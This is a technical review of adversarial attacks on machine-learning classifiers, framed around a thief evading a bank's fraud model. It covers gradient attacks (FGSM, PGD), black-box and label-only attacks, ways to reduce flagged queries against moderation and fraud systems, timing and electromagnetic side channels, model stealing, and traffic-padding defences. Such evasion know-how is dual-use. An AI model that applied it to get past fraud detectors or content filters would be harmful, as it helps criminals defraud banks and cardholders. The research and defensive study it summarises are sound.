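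The researchers report an average success rate of 95%, but success required an average similarity of only 50%. The medical questions followed a template, and the retrieved examples already scored 0.94 for similarity in meaning to the victims' questions before any reconstruction. Reconstruction helped most clearly with the legal answers. On a scale where 1 means identical characters, the retrieved examples scored 0.42 and the reconstructions scored between 0.49 and 0.94, depending on the deployment. The attack would be much harder against varied conversations for which the attacker has no close examples.

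### Constant-rate sending and other traffic shaping

A stronger defence makes the traffic independent of the text. The service sends packets of one fixed size at fixed intervals and fills them with dummy data when the model has nothing ready. The observer then learns only how long the stream lasts, and the service can hide most of that too by extending every stream to one of a few standard durations.

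This idea comes from research on hiding which websites people visit. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) says such schemes add more than 100% extra traffic and calls them impractical. It also argues that a system that puts efficiency first can't eliminate leakage entirely. *Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage* (2026) describes a re-examination of nine supposedly efficient defences for web browsing, most of which did not provide the protection claimed for them. Attackers got around defences that disguised either size or timing by using the other.

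The extra traffic from sending packets at a fixed rate is easier to accept for text than for web pages. Fifty 300-byte packets a second come to 15 kilobytes a second, so a ten-second answer takes 150 kilobytes, about as much as one photograph on a web page. The total would still be large for a provider with millions of users. The rate must also suit the model's speed, because text queues up if the rate is too slow, while a faster rate sends more dummy data.

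NetShaper offers a compromise. It adjusts the size and timing of traffic at regular intervals and adds enough randomness to satisfy differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much an observer can learn. For any two streams x and x′ that differ by no more than a set amount, and any set S of traffic patterns:

P(M(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(x′) ∈ S) + δ

M(x) is the traffic that the observer sees, and smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger protection. If δ is negligible and ε is 1, one observation can multiply the observer's odds between the two streams by at most e, or about 2.7. Odds of 1 to 10,000 would rise to at most 2.7 to 10,000, too low to single anyone out. This limit also holds against better attacks in the future, unlike the results of a test against today's classifiers. It depends on choosing a set amount large enough to cover the differences between real answers, and protecting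 larger differences requires more data or delay.

Microsoft advises worried users to choose services without streaming or to use a virtual private network (VPN). A VPN hides the chatbot's address from someone on the same Wi-Fi, but it doesn't necessarily change the pattern of packet sizes and the gaps between packets, and the VPN operator can watch the traffic instead.

The simplest solution for the fraud-scoring service is not to stream. A program can't act on half a label, so the bank gains nothing from receiving the response in pieces. Streaming is useful only where a person reads as the model writes, as with the customer chatbot or an analyst's assistant. In those cases, the bank could combine batching with fixed-size padding on the connection to the reader.

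## How does a small change to an input make a classifier wrong?

The thief at the checkout needs a payment that the fraud model labels "legitimate" and that still buys something worth stealing. Padding and encryption do not prevent this attack. Researchers treat the search for such a payment as an optimisation problem. The attacker adds a change δ to the feature vector x, and the perturbation budget ε limits the size of δ.

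### Evasion as an optimisation problem

In an untargeted attack, any wrong answer will do. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the attacker's problem as:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) subject to δ ∈ S

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, y is the true label, and S is the set of changes the budget allows. L is the loss, the number that training is designed to reduce. It is high when the model gives the true label a low probability.

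In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong label, t. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, use an objective that compares t with its strongest rival:

minimise f_t(x + δ) = max_{i≠t} h_i(x + δ) − h_t(x + δ)

The model's score for label i is h_i. The attack succeeds when f_t falls below zero, because the target label t then has the highest score. An attacker who wants a safety margin can aim for a value below −κ instead. Targeted and untargeted attacks differ for a classifier with many labels, such as one that names the object in a photograph. They are the same for the fraud model, because the only wrong label for a fraud is "legitimate".

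The attacker also needs a way to measure the size of a change. The table shows two changes to a payment with 1,000 features, each measured in four common ways.

| Measure | What it measures | Every feature moves by 0.1 | One feature moves by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Number of features changed | 1,000 | 1 |
| L1 | Sum of the changes | 100 | 3 |
| L2 | Straight-line distance | 3.16 | 3 |
| L∞ | Largest single change | 0.1 | 3 |

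The first change is thirty times smaller than the second by L∞ but a thousand times larger by L0. The right measure depends on what takes the attacker effort or risks exposure. Research on images often uses L∞ because people rarely notice a tiny change to every pixel. A spammer who has to add words to an email cares more about the number of words added.

### A linear fraud model

Suppose the fraud model has 1,000 features on a common scale, where 1 means one standard deviation among past payments. The model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant b to get a score z, and converts z into a probability with the logistic function:

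z = w·x + b

P(fraud) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Every weight is either +0.02 or −0.02. The thief's payment has z = 1.2, which gives a probability of 0.77, so the bank blocks it at a threshold of 0.5. A probability of 0.5 corresponds to z = 0, so the thief has to lower z by more than 1.2.

If the thief could move every feature by up to 0.1, the best plan would be to lower the features with positive weights and raise those with negative weights. Each move lowers z by only 0.002, but together they lower it by:

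0.1 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 2.0

The score falls to −0.8 and the probability to 0.31, so the payment goes through. Moving every feature by slightly more than 0.06 would have been enough.

Random changes of the same size have almost no effect. If each feature moves up or down by 0.1 with equal probability, most of the effects cancel, and z typically shifts by about 0.06 (0.002 × √1,000). A bank that tests its model with random noise could therefore conclude that the model is very stable and never find the combination of changes that makes it wrong.

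*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general rule that changing each of n features by at most ε (an L∞ budget of ε) can shift the score by up to ε × m × n, where m is the average magnitude of the weights. The shift therefore grows with the number of features, unless the weights shrink in proportion.

A real thief controls far fewer than 1,000 features. With 50, the same step of 0.1 lowers z by only 0.1, to 1.1. The probability is then 0.75, and the bank still blocks the payment. To succeed, the thief would have to move each of the 50 features by more than 1.2 standard deviations. If the standard deviation of purchase amounts were €300, the price of the €900 laptop would have to change by more than €360.

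### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network does not have one fixed weight per feature, but it does have a gradient, g, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each feature increases. For a small change:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ·g

To make δ·g as large as possible while no feature moves by more than ε, the attacker moves each feature by the full ε in the direction given by the sign of its gradient:

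δ = ε × sign(g)

Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes only one gradient calculation. In the linear fraud model, the gradient for a true fraud is −(1 − P) × w, or about −0.23w for the thief's payment. Its signs are the opposite of the weights' signs, so FGSM produces the same plan described above. FGSM finds the worst possible change within the budget for a linear model, but only approximates it for a deep network.

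The approximation was good enough to fool the networks of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues first attacked a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Changing each pixel by at most 0.25 raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. That is a large change, but people can still read the digits because nearly all the pixels are black or white. With the same limit, a deeper network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. The GoogLeNet network misclassified one photograph after changes of at most 0.007 per pixel, which is about the smallest difference an ordinary 8-bit image can record.

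### Projected gradient descent

A network's gradient changes as the input moves, so a single large step can go wrong. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient each time:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α × sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

The step size is α, and Π is the projection, which brings the input back within the budget. The attack runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original input.
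2. Calculate the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every feature by α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a feature is now more than ε from its original value, move it back to the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the loss stops rising.

With a budget of 0.1 and a step of 0.03, a feature that starts at its original value moves to 0.03, 0.06 and 0.09 above that value if the gradient keeps the same sign. The fourth step would take it to 0.12, so the projection returns it to 0.1. If the sign changes after the second step, the third step moves the feature back towards its original value, a correction FGSM cannot make.

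Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters by running PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended far apart but reached very similar losses. From this they conjecture that no other gradient-based attack will find inputs with much higher loss than PGD. They concede that such inputs could exist but be rare, so PGD is a demanding test, but passing it does not prove a model safe. An attacker needs white-box access to calculate these gradients, though the next section covers ways around that.

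### From spam filters to deep networks

The first formal work on evasion concerned spam. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, described a game between a filter and a spammer who pays for every change to an email. The spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that gets the email through:

minimise total cost subject to total reduction in spam score ≥ gap

The gap is the distance between the email's score and the filter's threshold. If even the cheapest way to close it costs more than a delivered email is worth, the spammer leaves the email alone. In one experiment, the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, and the number of spam emails that an ordinary filter missed rose from 94 to all 481. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the filter missed 408. The spammer in these tests knew everything about the filter, which Dalvi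 and colleagues admit is unlikely in practice.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped that assumption and asked how an attacker could find a cheap evasion just by submitting trial messages. They measured cost as a weighted sum of the changes:

a(x) = Σ aᵢ × |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

Here xᵃ is the message the spammer would ideally send, and aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. Against a linear classifier with continuous features, the lowest-cost evasion changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost. The fraud model is a special case because its weights all have the same size. If every feature also has the same unit cost, moving one by 60 standard deviations has the same total cost as moving all 1,000 by 0.06 each. Only the second change would look like an ordinary payment, so a simple sum of costs can be a poor measure of what an attacker can do undetected.

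In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) used gradients to attack non-linear classifiers as well. Their method already had the main parts of PGD: a series of gradient steps with a projection back into the allowed region. They aimed for the lowest score they could reach, because a defender can stop an attack that barely crosses the threshold by moving the threshold slightly.

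Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on detectors of malicious PDF files that counted keywords in each file. Removing content can break a PDF, so the attack could only add keywords. A linear detector, set to flag 0.5% of harmless files by mistake, almost always missed the malicious file after 5 to 10 additions. Neural networks seemed much harder to evade, but mainly because their scores were almost flat far from the decision boundary, so the attack had no useful gradient to follow. The attack worked far better when it also favored changes that made the file resemble known harmless files. A model may therefore resist one gradient attack only because that attack lacks a useful gradient, and still be vulnerable to another.

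*Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) places this line of work before the discovery of adversarial examples in deep networks. The term itself comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They fixed the wrong label and looked for the smallest change that would produce it:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

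The change is r, the wrong label is l, and the last condition keeps all m pixel values valid. For every network and image they studied, the researchers found a change that people could hardly see. In one demonstration, a well-known network labelled a varied set of altered photographs "ostrich". Random noise was far less effective. Digits with so much noise that people could hardly read them were still classified correctly about half the time, whereas much smaller, deliberately chosen changes reduced accuracy to zero.

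### Payments and programs that still have to work

An attacker can change the pixels of a digital image almost at will. A thief cannot edit a feature vector, and can only make a different payment. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore separate the feature space, which holds the vectors a model reads, from the problem space, which holds real objects such as programs and payments. If z is the object, φ the process that turns it into features and T a series of changes to it, the attacker's problem becomes:

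minimise f_t(φ(T(z))), where φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

Here δ is the change the attacker intends, and η is its side effects. Suppose the thief buys two €450 phones instead of one €900 laptop, to make the amount less suspicious. The number of purchases that day also goes up, which may raise the score again. Side effects can help or hurt the attacker, who often can't calculate them in advance.

Pierazzi and colleagues list four constraints on T:

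- **Available changes.** The thief can choose the amount and the delivery address, but cannot edit the cardholder's history.
- **Preserved function.** Malware must still do its harm, and the payment must still buy goods the thief can use or sell.
- **Plausibility.** The result has to look normal to a person who checks it, such as a fraud analyst.
- **Robustness to preprocessing.** The change has to survive any cleaning before the model runs. One earlier attack added permissions to Android apps, but a simple check for unused permissions could remove them.

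They also prove that if no allowed change to the feature vector fools the model, no real object can fool it either. If some allowed change does fool the model, they prove that a real object can too, provided the attacker can build one for every allowed feature vector. This condition roughly holds for digital images, but a thief can rarely meet it with payments.

Even under these constraints, their attack worked against DREBIN, an Android malware detector. DREBIN is a linear classifier that checks which components an app contains, such as permissions and web addresses. Their program took working pieces of code from harmless apps, along with everything each piece needed to run, and added them to malware. It removed nothing, so the malicious part still worked. In experiments using a collection of 170,000 apps, the modified malware evaded both DREBIN and a hardened version that spreads its weights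 more evenly to force an attacker to change more features. Creating each evasive app took a few minutes on average. However, the attacker had complete knowledge of the classifier, and the detector read each app's code without running it.

### Two financial datasets with opposite results

In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) measured how such constraints affect attacks on financial models. They attacked neural networks with a form of PGD, using ten steps and a budget of 0.1 on standardised features. One dataset contained Lending Club loans and another, IEEE-CIS, contained online payments.

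An ordinary gradient attack produces records that could not exist. It might make a card 60% Visa and 40% Mastercard, or change a loan's size without changing its instalments. For a loan of A with monthly interest rate r over t months, the instalment has to be:

instalment = A × r(1 + r)ᵗ / ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1)

The researchers first ran the attack without such rules and discarded the invalid records afterwards. They then built the rules into the attack, so it repaired the record after each step. A third version kept the rules and could change only the features that a borrower or customer might control. The table shows how many valid records changed the model's prediction, averaged over three runs.

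| Version of the attack | Loans | Online payments |
|---|---|---|
| No rules; invalid records discarded afterwards | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| Record repaired after each step | 2,071.0 | 93.7 |
| Record repaired, and only controllable features changed | 2,832.3 | 4.3 |

The attack in the first row was bad at producing valid records, so that row alone would make both models look safe. Once the attack respected the rules, the loan model failed hundreds of times more often. Limiting the attack to controllable features even increased its success on loans, probably because it then stopped changing other fields whose rules the repair step didn't enforce.

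For online payments, the same limit removed nearly all the successful attacks. Zeng and colleagues explain that the model relied mostly on features outside the customer's control, as in the linear example with 50 features out of 1,000. The result is encouraging for the bank, but it depends on a deliberately cautious list of controllable features and on a budget that is not measured in money. A thief may be willing to change a few features by much more than 0.1. The counts also include every changed prediction, so some may be genuine payments that the attack caused the model to flag as fraud, which would not help a thief.

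### Pockets and limited data

Researchers still disagree about why small changes can have such large effects. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in small "pockets" that are rare in natural data and hard to find by random sampling. But when Goodfellow and colleagues moved an input further in the FGSM direction, they found that the network stayed wrong over long, unbroken stretches. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), an overview of the competing explanations, also reports that adversarial examples form dense regions.

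A related explanation, from Biggio and colleagues, is that a finite training set provides little evidence about regions of the input space where real examples are scarce, so a model's scores there are largely unconstrained. Goodfellow and colleagues' tests with random-noise images fit this account. One network gave 98.35% of the images a probability above 0.5 of being some digit, with an average confidence of 92.8%.

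If limited training data explains adversarial examples, it must do more than make each model learn accidents of its own training set. Szegedy and colleagues trained networks on separate halves of a digit dataset and found that many adversarial examples for one also fooled the other. Goodfellow and colleagues combined twelve networks, which should average out individual quirks, but an attack on the whole group still caused a 91.1% error rate. Limited data could still explain these results if different training sets leave the same regions of the input space empty.

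### Local linearity

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models, so many small effects add up, as in the fraud example. The success of FGSM supports this, since the method assumes the loss is roughly linear near the input. The theory also explains why one attack works on several models, because models trained for the same task tend to learn similar weights. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an altered digit, they gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. For the deep network and a deliberately non-linear classifier, the figure was only 54.3%.

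*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) provides the most direct evidence against the theory. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined together, and the researchers calculated where those pieces meet. An image and its adversarial version usually lay on different pieces, and the path between them crossed more boundaries than a path in a random direction. The researchers conclude that this falsifies the theory's basic assumption, which seems too strong, because a path can cross many boundaries and still be nearly straight if the slope changes little at each one. The result does rule out the simplest version of the theory, in which one linear piece covers both images. Mądry and colleagues also found changes that fooled the classifier despite pointing against the original gradient, which a purely linear model would not allow.

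### Useful but fragile features

A third explanation is that models learn patterns that do predict the label but that a small change can destroy or imitate. A fraud model might learn that purchases at 4 a.m. are risky. This may be true of past payments, but a thief can easily wait until noon.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) describes the best-known evidence, a 2019 experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. They trained a new model on images with wrong labels and small adversarial changes towards those labels. For instance, a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat" and changed so that an existing model classified it as a cat. The new model still classified unaltered images correctly. The changes must therefore have contained information that is useful for recognising real cats, even though people see only a dog in the pictures.

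### Superposition

Gorton and Lewis propose a mechanism inside the network. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. (A "feature" here is a pattern the network has learned, rather than an input such as the purchase amount.) Overlap causes little trouble as long as few features are active at once. An attacker can activate many of them slightly, and their combined effect on a target feature is:

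Σ δᵢ × εᵢ

Here δᵢ is how strongly the attacker activates feature i, and εᵢ is that feature's overlap with the target. A hundred features with an overlap of 0.05, each activated by 0.2, add 1.0 to the target. This is the same arithmetic as in the linear fraud model, applied to internal features instead of inputs.

Gorton and Lewis tested whether superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions and so makes them overlap, leaves networks easier to attack. They used small networks that had to store 100 features in 20 dimensions. Making the features rarer in the data increased superposition, and the networks generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked inputs, reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a standard image network, they could test only the second effect, and only indirectly. A tool that separates a network's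 activity into features worked better on robust versions of the network, which suggests less overlap. They acknowledge that they couldn't change superposition directly in a real network, so they couldn't show that it causes the vulnerability there.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (August 2026) proposes that adversarial training makes a network abandon fragile features, so it has fewer features to store and they overlap less. In an artificial dataset where the researchers had decided in advance which features were fragile, the network dropped exactly those. This makes the ResNet18 result harder to interpret, because robust networks would show less superposition even if fragile features caused the vulnerability and the overlap was only a by-product.

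Superposition cannot be the whole explanation. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (October 2025), which found the predicted patterns in larger image classifiers, concludes that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability. The linear model that confused 3s with 7s had no hidden layer in which learned features could overlap. Decision trees, which banks often use, have no such layer either, and they have no gradient for an attacker to follow. Zeng and colleagues attacked a tree-based model of online payments with a method that needs no gradients, and its area under the precision-recall curve fell to 0.037, lower than the neural network's 0.109 under the same attack. Only about 3% of the altered records were valid payments, so the result is better evidence of the model's weaknesses than of what a thief could do at the checkout.

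## How can an attacker evade a model they cannot see, and do leaked outputs help?

An attacker without a model's parameters can train an imitation of the model, estimate its gradients from the scores it returns, or search for its decision boundary using labels alone. These methods normally require feedback from the model. Leaked outputs can supply that feedback when a service withholds it, but they are much more useful if the attacker can also choose the inputs.

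### Training a surrogate

The attacker knows every parameter of a surrogate, so they can run an ordinary gradient attack on it and submit the resulting input to the real model. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to make similar mistakes. Researchers call this transferability.

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed that an attacker can train a useful surrogate from the target's labels, without its scores or its training data. Their method has five steps:

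1. Collect a small set of typical inputs, such as ten images of each handwritten digit.
2. Submit them to the target and record the labels.
3. Train the surrogate on these labelled inputs.
4. Create a new input from each existing one, by moving it a short way in a direction that changes the surrogate's answer.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a few times, then attack the surrogate.

The fourth step uses this formula:

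x′ = x + λ × sgn(∂F_y(x)/∂x)

F_y is the surrogate's score for y, the label the target gave to x, and λ is the step size. The new inputs show the attacker how the target behaves where the surrogate's answer is changing, which is the information the attacker needs most. When the researchers used random noise instead, the surrogate failed to learn. Each round doubles the number of inputs, so 100 starting images become 800 after three rounds.

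A deep network hosted by the company MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of the altered inputs. Models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19% and 88.94%, and *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that these two attacks used labels for only 800 inputs. The method also got past defences that hide the target's gradients, because the surrogate still had usable gradients.

The researchers had set up all three models in their own accounts. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that customers train the Google service used in these tests on their own data. The paper describes an attack on a different product, Google Cloud Vision, which Google had trained on its own much larger datasets.

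Transfer can also be much less reliable. In *When Side-Channel Attacks Break the Black-Box Property of Embedded Artificial Intelligence*, Coqueret and Sentieys (2023) attacked a digit classifier on a small chip. Only about 57% of the adversarial examples made on a surrogate fooled the target. The conditions were favourable, since the surrogate had the same architecture as the target and was trained on a tenth of the target's training images.

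### Estimating gradients from scores

If the service returns scores, the attacker can measure the gradient directly. They submit the input with one feature slightly raised, submit it again with that feature slightly lowered, and compare the two scores:

∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ (f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h

Here h is the size of the change, and eᵢ means that only feature i changes. An attack called ZOO works this way. A full gradient takes two queries per feature, so the linear fraud model in the previous section would need 2,000 queries for its 1,000 features, and a digit image of 784 pixels would need 1,568. The attacker then takes a step and measures again.

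*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses random search instead of estimating gradients. *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) describes the steps. The program picks a small square at a random place in the image and changes its pixels by as much as the budget allows. It keeps the change if the score moves in the attacker's favor and otherwise discards it. The squares get smaller as the attack proceeds.

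On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, this took between a half and a third as many queries as the best earlier attack of its kind. It sometimes succeeded more often than white-box attacks. Random search doesn't depend on the gradient, so it still works on models whose scores are too flat for a gradient attack to use. Squares suit images because neighbouring pixels are related. A payment has no such layout, so an attacker would have to group its features in some other way.

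### Following the boundary with labels alone

Some services return only a label. The attacker can still learn which side of the decision boundary each input falls on, and can use many such answers to find a point on the boundary close to the original input. HopSkipJump, published in 2020, is a well-known attack of this kind. Applied to the laptop purchase, it would work like this:

1. Start with a payment that the model accepts, even if it is nothing like the laptop purchase.
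2. Try payments between the accepted one and the blocked laptop purchase, halving the gap each time, until the boundary is close.
3. From that point, try n small random changes, r₁ to rₙ, and record whether the model accepts each one.
4. Combine the answers to estimate which direction leads further into accepted territory.
5. Move in that direction, then return to step 2 from the new point.

The estimate in the fourth step is an average:

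δ = (1/n) × Σ zᵢrᵢ

Here zᵢ is +1 if the model accepts the change and −1 if it doesn't. Each answer gives very little information, but together they indicate the boundary's orientation.

The first attack to use labels in this way, the Boundary Attack of 2017, needed more than 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) compared it with later attacks on an ImageNet classifier. The table shows the median number of queries each attack needed to bring the median change down to a set size. That size was 10 for straight-line distance (L2) and 8/255, or about 0.03, for the largest change to any pixel (L∞).

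| Measure | Attack | Total queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | OPT | 9,731 | 4,975 |
| L2 | Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 3,843 |
| L2 | Sign-OPT | 2,873 | 1,528 |
| L2 | HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 |
| L∞ | HopSkipJump | 3,591 | 1,789 |
| L∞ | RayS | 328 | 244 |

RayS needs the fewest queries because it simplifies the search. It considers only directions in which every pixel moves up or down by the same amount, reverses the direction for one block of pixels at a time, and keeps the reversal if it brings the boundary closer. However, it can't find very small changes, and HopSkipJump does better if the attacker can make enough queries.

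### The cost of a flagged query

The last column of the table counts the queries that the model put in the class the attacker was trying to escape. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that this number matters more than the total when the target is a security system. A social media site doesn't mind a user who uploads hundreds of holiday photos, but it may suspend one who uploads ten banned images. They write the attacker's cost as:

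cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged

An attack makes Q_total queries, of which Q_flagged are flagged. Every query costs c₀, and a flagged query costs an additional c_flagged, which is usually much larger. The existing attacks did poorly by this measure because at least half of their queries were flagged.

The main improvement was to replace the halving search. Suppose a bank would accept a certain purchase up to €410, and a thief knows only that €100 passes and €900 doesn't. To find the limit to within €25 by halving the gap, the thief tries €500, €300, €400, €450 and €425, and the bank blocks three of these five payments. If the thief instead starts at €125 and goes up in steps of €25, the search takes 13 payments, but the bank blocks only the last one. A compromise is to take large steps until the first refusal, then small steps within the last gap, in which case the bank blocks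 two payments.

With changes like this, Debenedetti and colleagues cut the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, depending on the attack. For RayS on the ImageNet classifier, flagged queries fell from 244 to about 103, while unflagged queries rose from 84 to roughly 290. Almost any attacker who risks suspension would benefit from this exchange.

The trade is much worse for HopSkipJump under the L2 measure. The stealthy version reduces flagged queries from 953 to about 610 but raises unflagged queries from 799 to more than 1.1 million. Overall, it costs nearly twice as much as the original if a flagged query costs 1,000 times as much as an unflagged one, but about a quarter less if the ratio is 10,000. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate from Facebook's and Twitter's published rules that the true ratio is between these two figures, so it's unclear whether the stealthy version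 would be worth using.

They also tried RayS on a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 pictures. The original attack needed 225 queries, 172 of which were flagged, while the stealthy version needed 311, 79 of which were flagged. If a platform restricted each account after seven violations, as Facebook did, an attacker would need about 12 accounts with the stealthy version instead of 25. The changes to the pictures were four times as large as in the ImageNet tests and visible to people, but the pictures were still recognisably sexual.

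A bank is a harder target. It may block a card at the first alarm, in which case 79 flagged queries would use up 79 stolen cards. Each accepted payment gives the cardholder another chance to notice the fraud. It also changes the cardholder's history, so the boundary shifts while the thief is looking for it.

An attacker can avoid flagged queries entirely by training a surrogate on other data and submitting only the finished adversarial example. This is less likely to succeed, because the attacker has not adapted the example to the target. If the attacker queries the target for labels to train the surrogate, some of those queries will be flagged.

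### Processing time as feedback

A service can limit an attacker's feedback by returning only a label or by withholding the prediction. Nakai, Suzuki and Fujino (2021), in *Timing Black-Box Attacks*, showed that processing time can replace the missing scores. They describe their attack as the first to create adversarial examples from a side channel.

The target was a neural network on a microcontroller, the kind of small, cheap chip found in appliances and sensors. Each neuron passes on its input if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise. On this chip, the code took two processor cycles, or about 17 billionths of a second, longer for an active neuron (one with a positive input) than for an inactive one. These differences add up over the whole network, so the total time reveals roughly how many neurons are active.

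The attack tries to activate as many neurons as possible, since the extra activity tends to disrupt the answer. It times the network with each pixel made slightly lighter, then slightly darker, and keeps whichever change makes the network take longer. Testing every pixel in a 784-pixel image of a digit takes 1,568 queries. The attack then applies all the chosen changes together. If the model still gives the right answer, the attacker allows larger changes and starts again.

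The attacker must be able to feed inputs to the device and time its responses, but doesn't need the model's parameters, training data or scores. In the experiments, the attacker used the final label to decide when to stop, but not to choose the changes.

Nakai and colleagues increased the budget in steps of 0.05 until the model made a mistake, so they report the budget needed rather than a success rate at a fixed budget. On a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, the attack needed an average budget of 0.16 for 1,000 digits, compared with 0.35 for random noise. Nearly all the attacks on digits succeeded with a budget of 0.25 or less. For 1,000 small colour photographs, the average was 0.26, compared with 0.44 for random noise.

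Random noise is easy to beat, so attacks that use labels are a more useful comparison. Nakai and colleagues report that their timing attack needs 4,704 queries for a perturbation budget of 0.15, and cite 23,000 to 300,000 for label-only attacks on digits. But RayS has since needed only 328 queries on ImageNet, for a much smaller change. The tasks differ, so these counts aren't directly comparable, but timing may no longer save queries if the attacker can see the labels.

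The timing attack also depends heavily on the hardware. It did no better than random noise on a small graphics processor or on one of Google's AI chips, probably because both handle many neurons at once. The attack is therefore unlikely to threaten a fraud-scoring service in a data centre.

The researchers fixed the timing leak by adding two do-nothing instructions to the faster branch of the code, so that both branches took the same time. This used 56 more bytes of memory and made each prediction take about 0.001% longer. In a test on ten digits, the average budget the attack needed rose from 0.135 to 0.38, which was more than random noise needed.

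### Later timing and electromagnetic attacks

In *The Adversarial Implications of Variable-Time Inference*, Biton, Misra and colleagues (2023) found a timing difference in YOLOv3, a program that finds objects in pictures, that was large enough to measure over a network. YOLOv3's neural network first proposes many overlapping boxes that might contain an object, then a separate step removes the duplicates. When the network is more confident about an object, it proposes more boxes, and the second step takes longer. Response time therefore indicates confidence, even when the service doesn't report it.

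The attacker can magnify the difference by copying the same object many times into one picture. The rank correlation between the number of boxes and the duration of the second step was 0.83 with one copy and 0.90 with 49 copies. It was only slightly lower when the researchers estimated the duration from the total response time over a network connection.

To hide an object, the attack makes 20 random variations of the picture and measures how long the program takes to process each one. It combines the variations according to how much they sped up or slowed down the program, changes the picture slightly in that direction, and repeats until the program no longer detects the object. On 280 pictures, this needed smaller changes than a version of the attack that used only the program's answers. That shows timing contains useful information, but the researchers didn't compare the attack with a strong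 label-only attack such as HopSkipJump.

Coqueret and Sentieys used electromagnetic signals instead of time, recording a microcontroller's emissions with a nearby probe while the chip calculated the final scores. Five recordings of the same input were enough to recover all ten scores for a digit. They then used ZOO to craft adversarial examples from the recovered scores. Unlike the other two attacks, this one doesn't require the label, so it could work on a device that doesn't reveal one.

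The attacker first needs another copy of the chip running the same software. Coqueret and Sentieys made 1.9 million recordings on theirs to learn what each score looks like. Each adversarial example can then take up to 50,000 more recordings. They report a success rate of 100%, compared with about 57% for the surrogate, but the 100% is true by construction because ZOO works on the target itself, so every adversarial example it produces has already fooled the target. They note that ZOO sometimes fails to produce one within 10,000 steps. ZOO's changes were also larger on average than the surrogate's (7.54 against 5.80).

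Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, distinguish timing leaks of this kind from latency attacks, in which someone deliberately makes a model slow or expensive to run. They also describe the growing use of models that do less work on easy inputs, some of which stop early once their confidence is high enough. This trend could make timing more revealing. A fraud model built this way might answer quickly when a payment is obviously genuine or fraudulent, and slowly when it is close to the threshold. A thief would still have to separate that delay from those caused by the shop, the bank and the network.

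### Learning a model from its outputs

For some models, an attacker who sees exact scores can do better than train an approximate surrogate. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed how to recover the model itself. The simplest case is logistic regression, the type of model in the linear fraud example. If p is the score for a payment x, then:

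w·x + b = ln(p / (1 − p))

The attacker knows x and p, so each query gives one linear equation in the unknown weights w and constant b. A model with d features has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 suitable queries are enough to solve for them. The fraud model, with 1,000 features, would take 1,001 queries.

The table covers several kinds of model, which the researchers trained or downloaded from a public gallery. "Agreement" is the share of test inputs that the copy and the original labeled the same way.

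| Model | Attacker sees | Queries | Agreement | Must each query depend on earlier answers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Exact scores | 41 on average | 100% | No |
| Small neural network | Exact scores | 5,410 on average | Over 99.9% | No |
| Decision tree with 26 leaves | Labels and confidence | 1,150 | 100% | Yes |
| Logistic regression | Labels only | 827 on average | Over 99% | Yes |

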